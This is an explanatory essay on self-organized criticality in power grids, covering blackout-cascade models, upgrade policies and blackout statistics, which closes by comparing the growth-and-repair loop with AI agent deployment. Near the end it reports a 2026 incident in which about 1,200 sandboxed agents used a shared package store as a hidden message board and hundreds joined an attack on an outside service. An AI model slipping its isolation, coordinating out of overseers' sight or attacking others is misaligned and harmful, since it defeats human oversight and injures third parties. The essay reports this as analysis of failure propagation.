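Grid planners mostly use the n−1 criterion, and the OPA group had wondered since 2002 whether such rules might push grids toward criticality. Ren and colleagues tested this on the 118-node network by comparing two ways to choose which lines to upgrade. In one, they upgraded lines only after those lines had failed in a cascade that cut off customers. In the other, they ignored past cascades. Before each new cascade, they checked which lines would overload if any one of ten especially important lines failed, and they raised the limit of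 every line that would overload.

The planned grid needed about four times as much line capacity per megawatt delivered, and its average line loading was about 41% lower. In return, it had fewer small cascades, but the distribution of cascade sizes was otherwise almost the same as on the grid upgraded after failures. Extending the n−1 check from ten lines to fifty hardly changed the distribution. Ren and colleagues described upgrading as feedback, like that in a control system, and the n−1 check fits this description. Under the check, the grid gains just enough capacity to pass, then gains no more until growth uses up the surplus and it fails again.

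Planning worked much better in the simpler model. Po and colleagues added capacity to heavily loaded links before they broke. When they did this as soon as the average loading passed about 20%, blackouts became rare and the grid left the critical state. When they waited until it passed about 25%, the grid rarely reached that loading before a failure, so the upgrades were hardly ever made and the grid stayed critical. Acting at 20% required less new capacity in total than repairing links after they failed, but many more separate upgrades.

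The difference is probably due in part to where the spare capacity went. The maintenance in Po and colleagues' model spread it evenly. On Ren and colleagues' planned grid, some lines carried 10% of their limit and others 95%, which meant that much of the capacity the planners had added did little to help the lines that needed it. The n−1 check also covers only one failure at a time, whereas a simulated cascade could begin with several lines failing at once. Average loading is therefore a poor measure of how close a grid is to its critical point. It was about 70% in the OPA run and apparently only about 25% in Po and colleagues' model. On the planned grid, it fell by two fifths while large cascades remained about as likely.

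## Why preventing small blackouts can lead to larger ones

If blackouts lead to the repairs that hold a grid back from its critical point, a utility that gets better at preventing small blackouts will also make fewer repairs. In 2003, Carreras, Lynch and colleagues studied this effect with the OPA model, in which every overloaded line normally has a set chance of disconnecting. They changed this rule on the standard 118-node network so that overloaded lines stayed in service as long as there were fewer than ten of them. In their 2007 overview, Dobson and colleagues likened the change to operators dealing with overloads more effectively.

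Cascades with few line outages became rarer. But once growth and upgrades had reached a new balance, cascades with many outages were more common than without the protection.

The OPA model upgrades lines only after customers lose power, so when operators prevent a small blackout, they also prevent the upgrade that would have followed. Demand keeps growing at the same rate, and lines carry loads closer to their limits until blackouts again trigger enough upgrades to keep up. The operators' protection does little against the largest blackouts because it stops working once ten lines are overloaded.

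An engineer who tested the same measure on a grid with fixed demand and fixed lines would probably see only the benefit. Ren and colleagues distinguished this short-term reliability from the long-term reliability of a grid that keeps evolving, and noted that almost all the literature on power system reliability dealt with the short term. The harm may also take a long time to appear. In the OPA group's earlier run on a 73-node network, line loading took about 55 simulated years to level off. Dobson and colleagues considered it an open question how close real grids are to their balance. A utility might therefore have fewer blackouts for decades before large ones became more common, if they ever did.

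### Fewer disturbances in the toy model

In the toy model of growth and repair, suppose better operators stop half of the disturbances before any component fails, so $r$ falls from 10 to 5 a year. At first, cascades of every size become half as common. But repairs now lower λ by only 0.05 a year, while growth still raises it by 0.1, so λ rises from 0.8 until it settles at 0.9.

| | Ten disturbances a year | Five disturbances a year |
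|---|---|---|
| λ at the balance | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average cascade | 5 failures | 10 failures |
| Failures, and repairs, per year | 50 | 50 |
| Cascades that stop at one failure | 4.5 a year | 2 a year |
| Cascades of 100 failures or more | one in 70 years | one in 11 years |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that the number of failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events. Cascades of 100 or more failures become about six times as frequent, even though the total number of cascades halves.

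Preventing disturbances concentrates the same number of failures into fewer, larger cascades. Offsetting the same growth still takes 50 repairs a year, and since engineers repair only what has failed, there must also be 50 failures a year. Reducing the total requires slower growth, more effective repairs, or margin added before anything fails. For example, planned upgrades that cancelled half of the growth would also halve the failures, to 25 a year.

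The toy model removes disturbances regardless of how far they would have spread, whereas the OPA experiment stopped only small cascades. Much the same reasoning applies to both, though. OPA's upgrades also have to keep pace with demand, so if blackouts become less frequent and each upgrade stays the same size, each blackout has to overload more lines.

Whether this is a bad trade depends on how the cost of a blackout rises with its size. If cost is proportional to size, the blackouts in the two columns of the table have the same total cost. If cost rises faster than size, the grid with fewer cascades has the higher total cost. Motter and Yang (2017), in *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades*, recommended measuring risk as the probability of a cascade times its cost, because this accounts for the rare, very large cascades that become more likely when frequent ones are suppressed.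 A utility that only counted its blackouts would record the suppression as a success. Dobson and colleagues suggested that utilities should aim to limit small, medium and large blackouts jointly, rather than blackouts in general.

Operators could avoid the problem by responding to near misses as if they had been blackouts. In the toy model, the cascades they prevented would have averaged five failures each at the original balance, so engineers would have to make five repairs for each near miss to keep λ at 0.8. They would need to work out where each cascade would have spread, perhaps by simulating it. Making only one repair for each near miss would barely help, as λ would settle at 0.89 instead of 0.9. Dobson and colleagues observed that utilities do respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, but less intensely than to real ones. A filter that blocks an AI agent's small errors could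 likewise lead to larger failures if engineers counted each block as a success and did not investigate further.

### Forest fires and sandpiles

Dobson and colleagues compared their result to fighting forest fires. If crews put out small fires more effectively, brush builds up and trees grow closer together. A fire that escapes the crews is then more likely to become huge.

Blackouts resemble forest fires in how stress builds up, but less in how it is relieved. A small forest fire burns fuel that would have fed a larger one, whereas a small blackout helps only through the upgrades that follow it, which engineers could make without the blackout. Putting out a small fire leaves its fuel in place, but fire crews can clear the brush themselves. In both systems, preventing small failures is dangerous when nothing else is done to relieve the stress.

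The sandpile resembles the forest more than the grid, because toppling itself removes sand. In *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013) simulated a sandpile on a random network of a million nodes, each with three neighbours. A node can hold two grains. A third makes it topple, sending one grain to each neighbour, and each moving grain has a 5% chance of disappearing on the way. A hypothetical controller can change only how often a new grain lands on a full node, which starts a cascade.

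When the controller allowed only 5% of new grains to start a cascade, very large cascades became more common than on the uncontrolled pile, which agrees with the OPA experiment. When it instead aimed 99% of grains at full nodes, large cascades became rarer and small ones more common. Aiming grains at full nodes is like setting off small avalanches on purpose before much snow has built up.

The reason is again that the average number of topplings per new grain is fixed. Each toppling moves three grains and loses 0.15 of a grain on average, so the pile needs an average of about 6.7 topplings to get rid of one new grain, whatever the controller does. If nearly every new grain starts a cascade, the cascades average about 6.7 topplings, but if only one in twenty does, they have to average about 133.

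Noël and colleagues also looked for the best policy. They gave each quiet step a benefit and each cascade a penalty that rose faster than the cascade's size. For many settings, the best policy allowed some small cascades in order to avoid the largest. A controller that maximized only short-term benefit would suppress as many cascades as possible, which would move even a pile safely below its critical point closer to that point.

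Deliberately triggering small failures makes less sense on a grid. Cutting off a town's power relieves the lines only until the power comes back on, and any lasting benefit would have to come from upgrades that engineers could make anyway.

### Adding margin instead of suppressing failures

The fixed totals suggest that preventing a failure is harmful in the long run if it also prevents the repair that would have followed and nothing replaces that repair. Adding margin avoids this harm because it strengthens the system in advance, as the repair would have. Other experiments with OPA mostly fit this distinction, though in some it is hard to tell which kind of measure the researchers were testing.

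*The Impact of Various Upgrade Strategies* (Newman, Carreras and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier experiment that made overloaded lines less likely to disconnect at every stage of a cascade, not only when fewer than ten were overloaded. Large blackouts became rarer, even though this measure also looks like suppression. Small ones became more common, so the total hardly changed. OPA upgrades every line that overloaded in a blackout, including those that stayed in service, so the measure probably slowed the spread of failures without preventing the upgrades. However, the cost of blackouts fell only with the logarithm of the improvement, so the measure was not very effective.

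Newman and colleagues then varied the loading at which a line first becomes liable to fail. Any line that failed was upgraded, even if no customer lost power. When lines became liable to fail at 80% of their hard limit rather than at 100%, the largest blackouts became up to five times rarer, and blackouts of all sizes became less than half as frequent. Lowering the threshold further helped much less, and the researchers suggested that a working margin of 20% to 30% was close to the best for their model.

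They interpreted this result in two ways. A utility might keep a 20% operating margin, upgrading lines well before their hard limits, and have fewer large blackouts. Or a utility whose lines fail at 80% of their limits might make them so reliable that they never fail below 100%, which would make the largest blackouts up to five times as common. More reliable lines do harm in this model because engineers have no reason to upgrade anything until the lines reach their limits, when the grid has the least spare capacity to absorb a failure.

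The margin also helped when the program upgraded lines before they failed. In another set of runs, it upgraded every line whose loading was above the threshold at the end of each day. Blackouts were only slightly less frequent than when it waited for lines to fail. The upgrades evidently kept the grid safer, and it made little difference whether a failure or a measurement prompted them.

This seems to conflict with the simpler grid model of Po and colleagues, in which upgrading links early worked much better than waiting. Timing probably explains the difference. In the OPA runs, preventive upgrades began at the same loading as failures, while Po and colleagues got their best results when upgrades began at an average loading below the level at which failures usually occurred.

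Po and colleagues also compared that rule, which depended on the average loading of the whole network, with two others:

- Upgrading every link whose own loading passed a threshold used less new capacity but required many more separate upgrades.
- Upgrading a fixed number of the most heavily loaded links at every step required little new capacity and few upgrades. Po and colleagues judged this routine maintenance the most cost-effective of the three, but it was less effective at eliminating failures unless the program upgraded about three or more links at each step, which took much more capacity.

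All three rules suppressed blackouts while using less new capacity in total than repair alone, because maintenance spreads the capacity more evenly. These grids had unlimited power stations and links that were cheap to upgrade one at a time, so the savings would probably be smaller on a real grid, where a new line can take years to build.

Newman and colleagues also tested duplicate lines. Doubling every line made large blackouts almost 30% less frequent, with little change in the overall number of blackouts. Tripling the lines brought almost no further benefit. They warned that a utility would come under pressure to use the spare line. If it did, it would have two fully loaded lines instead of one and would probably be more vulnerable than before.

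### Moving demand to quieter hours

Changing how a grid operates, without building anything, can change the risk of large blackouts. In *The impact of risk-averse operation on the likelihood of extreme events*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2009) studied a simple model of infrastructure. In the model, operators' risk aversion made failures less frequent but extreme events more likely.

Postponing demand had a better result. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues, 2020) extended OPA to track demand every five minutes on an artificial grid of 400 nodes. Demand peaked in the morning and evening. The researchers added random bursts of demand, such as many appliances switching on together, and gave each node smart devices that could postpone a burst when total demand was high. The devices ran the postponed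 tasks after demand had fallen, at random times so they did not all start at once.

Without the devices, the bursts caused many extra blackouts. With them, blackouts were about as frequent as on a grid with no bursts, provided a typical burst raised a node's demand by less than about a tenth. In one set of runs, blackouts involving only one or two overloaded lines disappeared. Medium-sized blackouts became somewhat more common, but the largest did not. The researchers attributed this to the devices moving the bursts to hours when the grid was less stressed, which the controls in their earlier studies could not do.

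As usual, preventing blackouts led to fewer upgrades and kept the lines more heavily loaded. On the grid without the devices, the extra blackouts led to extra upgrades, which lowered the average loading. The devices had also removed the bursts from the peak hours, though, so the grid that had them no longer needed those upgrades. Its loading was the same as on the grid without bursts. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the 2003 result. It shows that operators can safely prevent blackouts by removing the stress that causes them, at least while quiet hours have room for the extra demand.

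Larger bursts used up that room. Blackouts became more frequent as the bursts grew, and many shifted to the night and early morning. When bursts were three times the size at which control stopped being fully effective, the devices barely changed the distribution of blackout sizes.

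## What blackout records show and how else they can be explained

Simulated grids settle near a critical point because the simulations include growth and repair. To test whether real grids do the same, researchers have mostly used North American blackout records. Utilities there must report any disturbance that cuts off at least 300 megawatts (MW) of demand for more than 15 minutes, or more than 50,000 customers for an hour. The records also include some smaller events.

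In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (2004), Carreras, Newman and colleagues analysed the 427 blackouts reported from 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days. They measured size by power lost, customers affected and energy not delivered. On every measure, the sizes of large blackouts approximately followed a power law, with exponents between −1.3 and −2. At −1.3, a blackout ten times as large is about 20 times rarer, and at −2 it is 100 times rarer.

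When Carreras and colleagues removed the weather-related blackouts, about half of the total, the distribution stayed the same within the accuracy of their method. This suggests that the heavy tail did not simply reflect the sizes of storms.

Dobson and colleagues collected similar exponents from other countries:

| Grid | Exponent | Measure of size |
|---|---|---|
| North America | −1.3 to −2.0 | Several |
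| Sweden | −1.6 | Energy not delivered |
| Norway | −1.7 | Power lost |
| New Zealand | −1.6 | Energy not delivered |
| China | −1.8 | Energy not delivered |
| China | −1.9 | Power lost |

Most of these exponents are steeper than the −1.5 of a branching process at its critical point. But the −1.5 applies to the number of components that fail, which need not be proportional to the power lost.

### How good the evidence for heavy tails is

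Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009), in *Large Blackouts in North America*, tested the power law on records from 1984 to 2006. They merged reports that described the same event, which mattered because the August 2003 blackout alone had produced six. They also adjusted sizes for growth in demand and population. A power law fitted the large blackouts far better than a Weibull distribution, a family that includes the exponential. Its exponent was about −2.2 for power lost. (Hines and colleagues, like several others, published the exponent for blackouts of at least a given size, which is smaller by one. All the exponents in this section are on the steeper scale.)

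The power law fits only blackouts above about 1,000 MW, and the August 2003 blackout, the largest on record, cut off about 62,000 MW. The fit therefore covers less than a hundredfold range of sizes, which is too narrow to rule out other heavy-tailed curves such as the log-normal. Extending the curve beyond the data is also risky. Hines and colleagues used it to estimate that the largest North American blackout in a century would cut off 186,000 MW, which is more than the entire western grid carries.

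Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed the eastern and western grids separately over the same 22 years. They corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts, because utilities had filed the original reports in a hurry. The exponents for power lost were −1.98 in the west and −1.82 in the east, although the eastern data fitted a power law poorly.

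They also estimated that, if cost is proportional to the power lost, western blackouts above 1,000 MW carry nearly three times as much risk as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. Large blackouts tend to last longer, and a rough allowance for this raises the ratio to about twelve. Planners have good reason to worry about large blackouts even if their sizes do not follow an exact power law.

But a heavy tail does not show that failures cascade. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected records of individual component failures in Europe and North America, excluding blackouts. The energy that failed generators could not supply still had a heavy tail, with exponents between about −1.3 and −2.0, the same range as for North American blackouts. Much of the tail came from repair times, since a few generators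 stayed out of service for very long periods.

### Links between one blackout and later ones

If repairs change a grid for years, the sizes of blackouts far apart in time should be related. In their 2004 paper, Carreras and colleagues looked for such a relation with the Hurst exponent, $H$, which was first used to study reservoirs. The calculation works as follows:

1. List the size of the blackout on each day, with zero for days without one, and keep a running total.
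2. Cut the series into blocks of $m$ days.
3. In each block, divide the range of the running total by its standard deviation, then average the results over all the blocks.
4. Repeat with longer blocks to see how fast the average grows.

The average grows roughly as $m^H$, where $m$ is the block length. If blackouts are unrelated to one another, $H$ is 0.5, so making the blocks 100 times longer multiplies the average by 10. Bad periods tend to follow other bad periods if $H$ is above 0.5, and good periods if it is below 0.5.

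Carreras and colleagues found values of $H$ close to 0.6 for blocks of 100 to 3,000 days. An earlier analysis of only five years of data had given somewhat higher values. The researchers then ran a sandpile model, treating each step as a day and adding sand at a rate that made avalanches as frequent as blackouts. The sandpile gave a very similar curve, and its avalanche sizes had nearly the same distribution as the blackouts once the researchers rescaled them.

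This is weaker evidence for repair than it may seem. In the OPA model, good periods tended to follow bad ones on timescales longer than about two years, which corresponds to an $H$ below 0.5. The sandpile's similar value shows that an $H$ near 0.6 is compatible with a restoring mechanism, but any slow change in the number or size of reported blackouts, such as a change in reporting habits, can also raise $H$. The method is also least reliable for the longest blocks, over which growth and repair would act, because a 15-year record contains very few of them.

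The 2016 analysis found a weaker pattern:

| | North America | Western grid | Eastern grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ for power lost | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| $H$ for customers affected | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Carreras and colleagues described the eastern correlations as mild and the western ones as weaker and less conclusive. Both grids had growing demand and engineers who made repairs after blackouts, so the theory does not obviously explain why only one showed a correlation.

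A dispute about the timing of blackouts suggests one possible reason. In 2004, Carreras and colleagues reported that the waiting times between blackouts followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the triggers occurred at random. They argued that the correlations must therefore come from the grid itself. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, extended the data to 2002 and found that there were too many long waits for an exponential distribution and that about 30% of blackouts happened in July and August. Since they expected a self-organized critical system to have exponential waiting times, they questioned whether the theory applied to blackouts.

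Missing data may explain part of this disagreement. The longest wait between blackouts in Weron and Simonsen's data up to 1998 was 252 days. Hines and colleagues found no reports for most of 1998 and concluded that this was a collection error, so the 252-day wait is probably that gap in the records.

In 2016, Carreras and colleagues replied that the waiting times fit random triggers whose average rate changes slowly. They added that waiting times are evidence of how blackouts start, not of whether the grid is critical. The reply answers the objection but weakens their own evidence from the Hurst exponent. In their fit, the rate of blackouts varied about eightfold in the east and just over twofold in the west. The eastern grid also has the clearer correlation, so the changing rate alone may have produced it, without any effect from repairs.

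### Trends over time and the effect of load

Hines and colleagues found that large blackouts had not become rarer after 23 years of repairs. The median number of blackouts a year affecting at least 50,000 customers rose from 11.5 before 1998 to 23.5 afterwards, but much of the rise was in the smaller events and may have come from better reporting. The researchers therefore looked only at blackouts of at least 300 MW, adjusted for demand, and excluded those caused by hurricanes, ice storms and other natural disasters, but still found no significant decrease. The 2003 blackout affected 17% of the US population, compared with about 15% for the 1965 blackout.

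A balance between growth and repair would produce this result. So would ineffective repairs, or the neglect that NERC described after 2003. The frequency of blackouts cannot show which explanation is right, and their average size is even less informative. Carreras and colleagues calculated that western blackouts above 100 MW cut off about 1,500 MW on average, but that a single year's average would fall within 500 MW of this figure only 15% of the time. Even a ten-year average would come that close only about half the time.

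The effect of load is a better test of whether grids run near a critical point. As a simulated grid approaches its critical load, large cascades become a bigger share of the total. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (Biswas and Goehring, 2018) compares 1,193 US outages from 2002 to 2016 by time of day and season. Demand differs by about 35% between night and day. The exponent of the size distribution was −2.15 by day and −2.78 at night, so outages at least ten times as large were about 14 times rarer by day and 60 times rarer at night. The distribution was also flatter in summer (−2.22) than in winter (−2.74), and the day–night difference appeared in each of the three regions with the most reports.

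Storms may account for part of this. They defined summer as July to October, which includes most of the hurricane season, and did not remove weather-related outages. Hines and colleagues found that blackouts were 3.9 times as frequent in the late afternoon as around midnight, but that storms also peaked in the afternoon. The risk of blackouts not caused by storms was nearly constant throughout the year. The day–night comparison is therefore more convincing than the seasonal one, though it needs repeating without storm-related blackouts.

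### Careful design as a source of heavy tails

In the theory of highly optimized tolerance, heavy tails result from good design. Engineers have limited resources for protection and put most of them where they expect failures. Failures there stay small, but unexpected failures occur where there is little protection and can become very large.

For example, suppose faults of type $i$ occur with probability $p_i$ and cause a blackout of size $1/r_i$, where $r_i$ is the protection against them. The engineers choose the $r_i$ to minimize the average size

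$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

while keeping total protection fixed. The best choice makes $r_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. A fault that is four times rarer gets half the protection and causes a blackout twice as large. Doubling the size therefore makes a blackout four times rarer, which is a power law with an exponent of −2, close to the North American value. No component has to be near its limit, and demand does not have to grow.

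In *An Application of the Highly Optimized Tolerance Model to Electrical Blackouts*, Stubna and Fowler (2003) compared the theory with 15 years of outages on the western US grid. They found it hard to determine how protection should scale with the size of a blackout, given how the grid operates. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the model closely matched the power lost but not the number of customers affected. Dobson and colleagues described the results more favourably, reporting that the model could fit both measures by adjusting its two parameters. The fit improved when the model allowed for engineers putting some protection in the wrong places.

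Dobson and colleagues also noted that the exponent follows from assuming that blackouts spread in one dimension, like a fire along a fuse. Real cascades often jump to distant lines. They presented the theory as an alternative to their own and did not claim to have refuted it. The two theories overlap, since engineers who strengthen whatever failed last are also putting protection where they expect failures. But highly optimized tolerance describes a finished design, and it does not explain why blackouts in different years should be correlated or why large ones should be more common when the grid is heavily loaded.

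Hartmann and colleagues looked for signs of each theory in when components failed and how long outages lasted. Over short periods the failures looked random, but over longer periods they were correlated, which the researchers took as a sign of self-organized criticality. In their version, the number of repair crews tunes the system, because a company wastes money if it employs too many and endangers the grid if it employs too few. The lengths of outages fitted highly optimized tolerance better. Crews concentrate where failures are frequent, so even a trivial fault in a remote place can take a long time to fix. Hartmann and colleagues concluded that no full account of the power laws yet exists and that both mechanisms may contribute.

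### Large cities as a source of heavy tails

City sizes also follow a power law, and a blackout that reaches a large city affects many people. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) argues that the heavy tail of blackout sizes comes from the heavy tail of city sizes. The paper estimates an exponent of −2.37 for the populations of US cities and −2.31 for the number of customers affected by US blackouts from 2002 to 2018, a difference well within the statistical error.

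In their model, each node of the grid is a city whose demand is proportional to its population. Power stations are spread evenly among the cities, so small cities export power to large ones. When lines fail, the grid can split into islands, and an island with a large city may no longer have enough power. If one city is much larger than all the others, the size of the blackout is approximately

$$S = c\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)X$$

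where $X$ is the large city's demand, $n$ is the number of cities, $k$ is the number still in its island, and $c$ is the loading of the lines as a fraction of their emergency limits. Suppose a cascade in a six-city grid cuts off two small cities and the lines were loaded to 0.9. The large city then loses 0.9 × 2/6, or 30%, of its power. The blackout is always a fraction of the city's demand, so the sizes of the largest blackouts follow the same power law as the sizes of cities.

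Upgrading the lines makes large blackouts somewhat rarer in this model but does not change the exponent. Nesti and colleagues therefore doubted that upgrades were the best protection. They suggested local generation and storage, which would help people get through a blackout of a given length.

Their theory has trouble producing the power law on a grid of realistic size. It assumes that city sizes are random, but the cities on a real grid are fixed. Nesti and colleagues estimated that a fixed network would need around 10,000 nodes to show the power law. Their model of the German transmission grid had fewer than 600 and did not show it. The model supported another part of the theory, because 90% or more of its blackouts involved only one separation of the network. In a branching process, a large blackout builds up from many small steps.

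How closely the two exponents match also depends on the blackout data used. For customers affected between 1984 and 2006, Carreras and colleagues found an exponent of −1.82 and Hines and colleagues found −2.14. The theory also does not explain Biswas and Goehring's result, since cities are the same size at night as by day and the loading of the lines should not affect the exponent. Lower demand at night would also leave the exponent unchanged, because it would make every blackout smaller by a similar factor.

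Defenders of criticality can also point to simulations that produce power laws without any large cities. In the square-lattice model of Po and colleagues, described earlier, all consumers had the same average growth in demand. Differences in city size are therefore not needed to produce a tail, though they may well add to the one in records of customers affected.

### Cascades that are either tiny or enormous

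In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues investigated why blackout sizes follow a power law in some simulations but form two separate peaks in others, one of very small blackouts and one of very large ones. They tested two rules for overloaded lines on several model grids. Under one, all overloaded lines failed at once. Under the other, only the most overloaded line failed, and the program recalculated the flows before the next failure.

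When all the overloaded lines failed at once, the grid broke up quickly, each failure caused more failures than the last, and few cascades stopped midway. When they failed one at a time, the flows could readjust and a cascade had more chances to stop. On a simplified model of the western US grid that met the n−1 criterion, the largest blackouts typically disconnected about 40% of the lines when overloaded lines failed together and 6% when they failed one at a time. Both rules still gave two peaks. The researchers started these runs by removing two lines, and only about 3% of such pairs led to any further overload.

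Extra capacity made the second peak disappear. If every line could carry somewhat more than twice its normal flow, blackout sizes followed an approximate power law even when overloaded lines failed together. When lines failed one at a time, a capacity of 1.8 times the normal flow was enough. A very sparse artificial network also produced a power law, with an exponent of −1.5, even though all its consumers drew equal power.

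Overloaded lines on real grids usually fail one at a time, because a line needs time to heat up and sag into a tree. This makes the one-at-a-time rule more realistic, but the results still show that overloads and the n−1 criterion do not always produce a power law. The records cannot rule out a second peak. Carreras and colleagues noted that neither the eastern nor the western North American grid has ever failed completely, so the data do not extend to the largest possible blackouts. Spain and Portugal lost all their load in 2025, but one event is not enough to establish a second peak.

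Kornbluth and colleagues accepted that the power law in real records shows that grids are near a critical point. They doubted that self-organized criticality was the cause and thought a compromise between risk and cost more likely. Utilities want to avoid the catastrophic blackouts that occur when λ is above 1, but extra capacity is expensive, so they stop adding it when λ is just below 1.

That proposal does not explain how utilities find the critical point, since they do not routinely measure λ. The most obvious way is to respond to blackouts, spending more after a bad one and less when there are none, which is close to the loop of growth and repair. Dobson and colleagues had already included cost in their account, arguing that loading the grid more heavily becomes economic when blackouts are rare. The two explanations differ mainly in their predictions for when demand stops growing. Utilities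 that aim for a certain level of risk will cut spending until that risk returns, whereas utilities that simply repair what fails will keep making the grid safer.

Grids may also have more than one kind of critical point. In *Improving power-grid systems via topological changes*, Ódor, Papp and colleagues (2023) simulated alternating current on European networks of up to 13,420 nodes. They found power laws near the point where the network falls out of synchrony, a different failure from the overloads in OPA.

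### The years when demand stopped growing

US electricity demand was nearly flat for more than a decade from the late 2000s. Dobson and colleagues wrote in 2007 that assuming continued growth was safer, so the flat years are an unplanned test.

If growth and repair had been in balance, λ should have begun to fall when growth stopped, as fast as growth had been raising it. In the toy model of growth and repair, setting growth to zero gives

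$$(1-\lambda)^2=(1-\lambda_0)^2+2rut$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the value when growth stops and $t$ is the number of years since then. With the original numbers, λ falls from 0.8 to 0.51 after five years and 0.34 after ten. The average cascade shrinks from 5 failures to 2 and then to 1.5, and cascades of 100 failures practically disappear. The fall slows down because smaller cascades lead to fewer repairs.

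In the CASCADE model, growth of 1.8% a year doubles λ from 1 to 2 in between six and seven years if nobody makes any repairs. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a decade without growth could have a large effect if repairs continue.

None of the studies above compared the flat years with earlier ones, but a rough comparison using their published figures does not favour the theory. Carreras and colleagues counted 252 blackouts affecting more than 90,000 customers from 1984 to 2006, or about 11 a year. Nesti and colleagues counted 448 affecting more than about 140,000 customers from 2002 to 2018, or about 26 a year. Large blackouts apparently became more frequent during a period that was mostly flat.

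However, the two counts come from different databases, and both include storms. Utilities often file separate reports on the same event, which can inflate a count unless researchers merge them. The population also grew, and reporting to NERC became mandatory in 2007. So the rise is poor evidence that the grid became more dangerous.

The exponents do not show whether λ fell, either. If it had, large blackouts should have become a smaller share of the total, making the distribution steeper. The exponents for customers affected are −2.30 for 2002 to 2016 and −2.31 for 2002 to 2018, which are steeper than the −1.82 and −2.14 for 1984 to 2006. But Carreras and colleagues also cited an analysis of 18 years of earlier data that gave −2.3. Different choices of method and minimum size evidently change the exponent as much as the flat years might have.

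A better comparison would still face two difficulties. First, flows on some lines could grow even while total consumption stayed flat, because, as Weron and Simonsen noted, about half of US generation was being sold on wholesale markets over increasing distances. Second, reliability rules became mandatory at about the time consumption flattened, so it would be hard to tell whether any improvement came from slower growth or from the rules.

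Carreras and colleagues suggested measuring λ for line outages, which would suit the test better than blackout size. It does not have a heavy tail, and a year of records from one large utility is enough to estimate it. Researchers could calculate λ for each year before and during the flat period, leaving out storms, and compare it with actual line loading. If λ did not fall where loading had stopped growing and repairs had continued, that would be strong evidence against growth and repair as the explanation.

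### How well the records support each link

There is strong evidence that blackout sizes have heavy tails. The tails appear in records from several countries, under different measures of size, and whether or not weather-related blackouts are included. Whether they are exact power laws is less certain, but large blackouts are far too common to fit an exponential distribution.

The evidence that grids operate near a critical point is moderate and mostly indirect. The most useful evidence is that the distribution of blackout sizes is flatter during the day, which neither city sizes nor a fixed, optimized design readily explains. However, individual component failures have similar exponents without any cascade, and in the detailed Manchester simulation of a European grid, the critical load was nearly twice the load the grid was carrying.

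Blackout records only weakly support the claim that repair and growth bring grids to criticality. Large blackouts did not become rarer over two decades of repairs, and blackouts in the eastern grid were mildly correlated over time, but both findings have other plausible explanations. The claim rests mainly on simulations and has not yet been properly tested against the years with little growth.

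## How AI deployment compares with a growing grid

The loop of growth and repair does not depend on anything peculiar to electricity. For AI, the argument that growth and fixes together hold the system at a dangerous level of stress rests on four premises:

1. Deployment keeps adding stress.
2. One failure can cause others.
3. Fixes are local and follow failures.
4. Growth uses up whatever margin the fixes add.

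If all four conditions hold, λ should rise while nothing goes wrong, fall after an incident and then rise again. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, without growing stress, each fix would lower λ permanently, and if failures never caused other failures, λ would be zero however often agents made mistakes. Even if all four hold, AI is not necessarily near its critical point, because λ settles at a level that depends on how fast growth raises it and how much each fix lowers it, as in the toy model of growth and repair.

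*Looking Forward* (2025), a review of reliability problems in AI agents, compares cascades among agents with those in power grids and lists how to stop agent cascades as an open research problem. The comparison is useful but inexact in several ways.

### Load, margin and repair in AI

| On a grid | In AI deployment | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the lines | How many agents are running, how long they work unsupervised and what they have permission to do | These have no common unit |
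| Spare capacity | Human review and overlapping safeguards | No meter shows how much is left |
| Power shifting to other lines | One agent using another's output | The second agent may notice the mistake |
| Upgrade after a blackout | Incident-driven fix | A fix to the model can reach every copy |

Load is the hardest feature of a grid to match in AI deployment. Engineers measure the load on each power line in megawatts. Counting agents is not enough to measure the load on a company, because a thousand agents that can only read files may put less stress on it than one agent that can delete its databases.

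Failures also spread differently. When a power line fails, the power it carried shifts to other lines. Errors are not conserved in this way. A hundred agents can copy an error without weakening it, or the first agent to read it can discard it. Adding agents therefore raises λ only if they use and trust each other's work.

Grid engineers have a map of their lines, but AI agents can open connections that nobody planned. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another. The agents used a shared store of software packages as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on an outside service. An engineer looking only at the intended connections would have concluded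 that nothing could spread between these agents.

AI deployment also grows faster than a grid. A simulated grid took decades to settle into a steady balance, but companies change their models, tools and permissions within months, so AI deployment may never reach one. Deployment could still be dangerous if repair falls behind growth.

### Growth in the use of agents

AI agents are clearly doing more work, and more of it together. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) observed in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that few systems connected one AI model to another. Two years later, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that organisations were starting to adopt agents and moving from single agents to groups. By August 2026, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) described rapid deployment in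 *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, and expected agents to interact increasingly with those of other organisations.

The data on software development is firmer. Russo cites a public dataset of more than 930,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) that coding agents wrote in 116,211 repositories (shared bodies of code).

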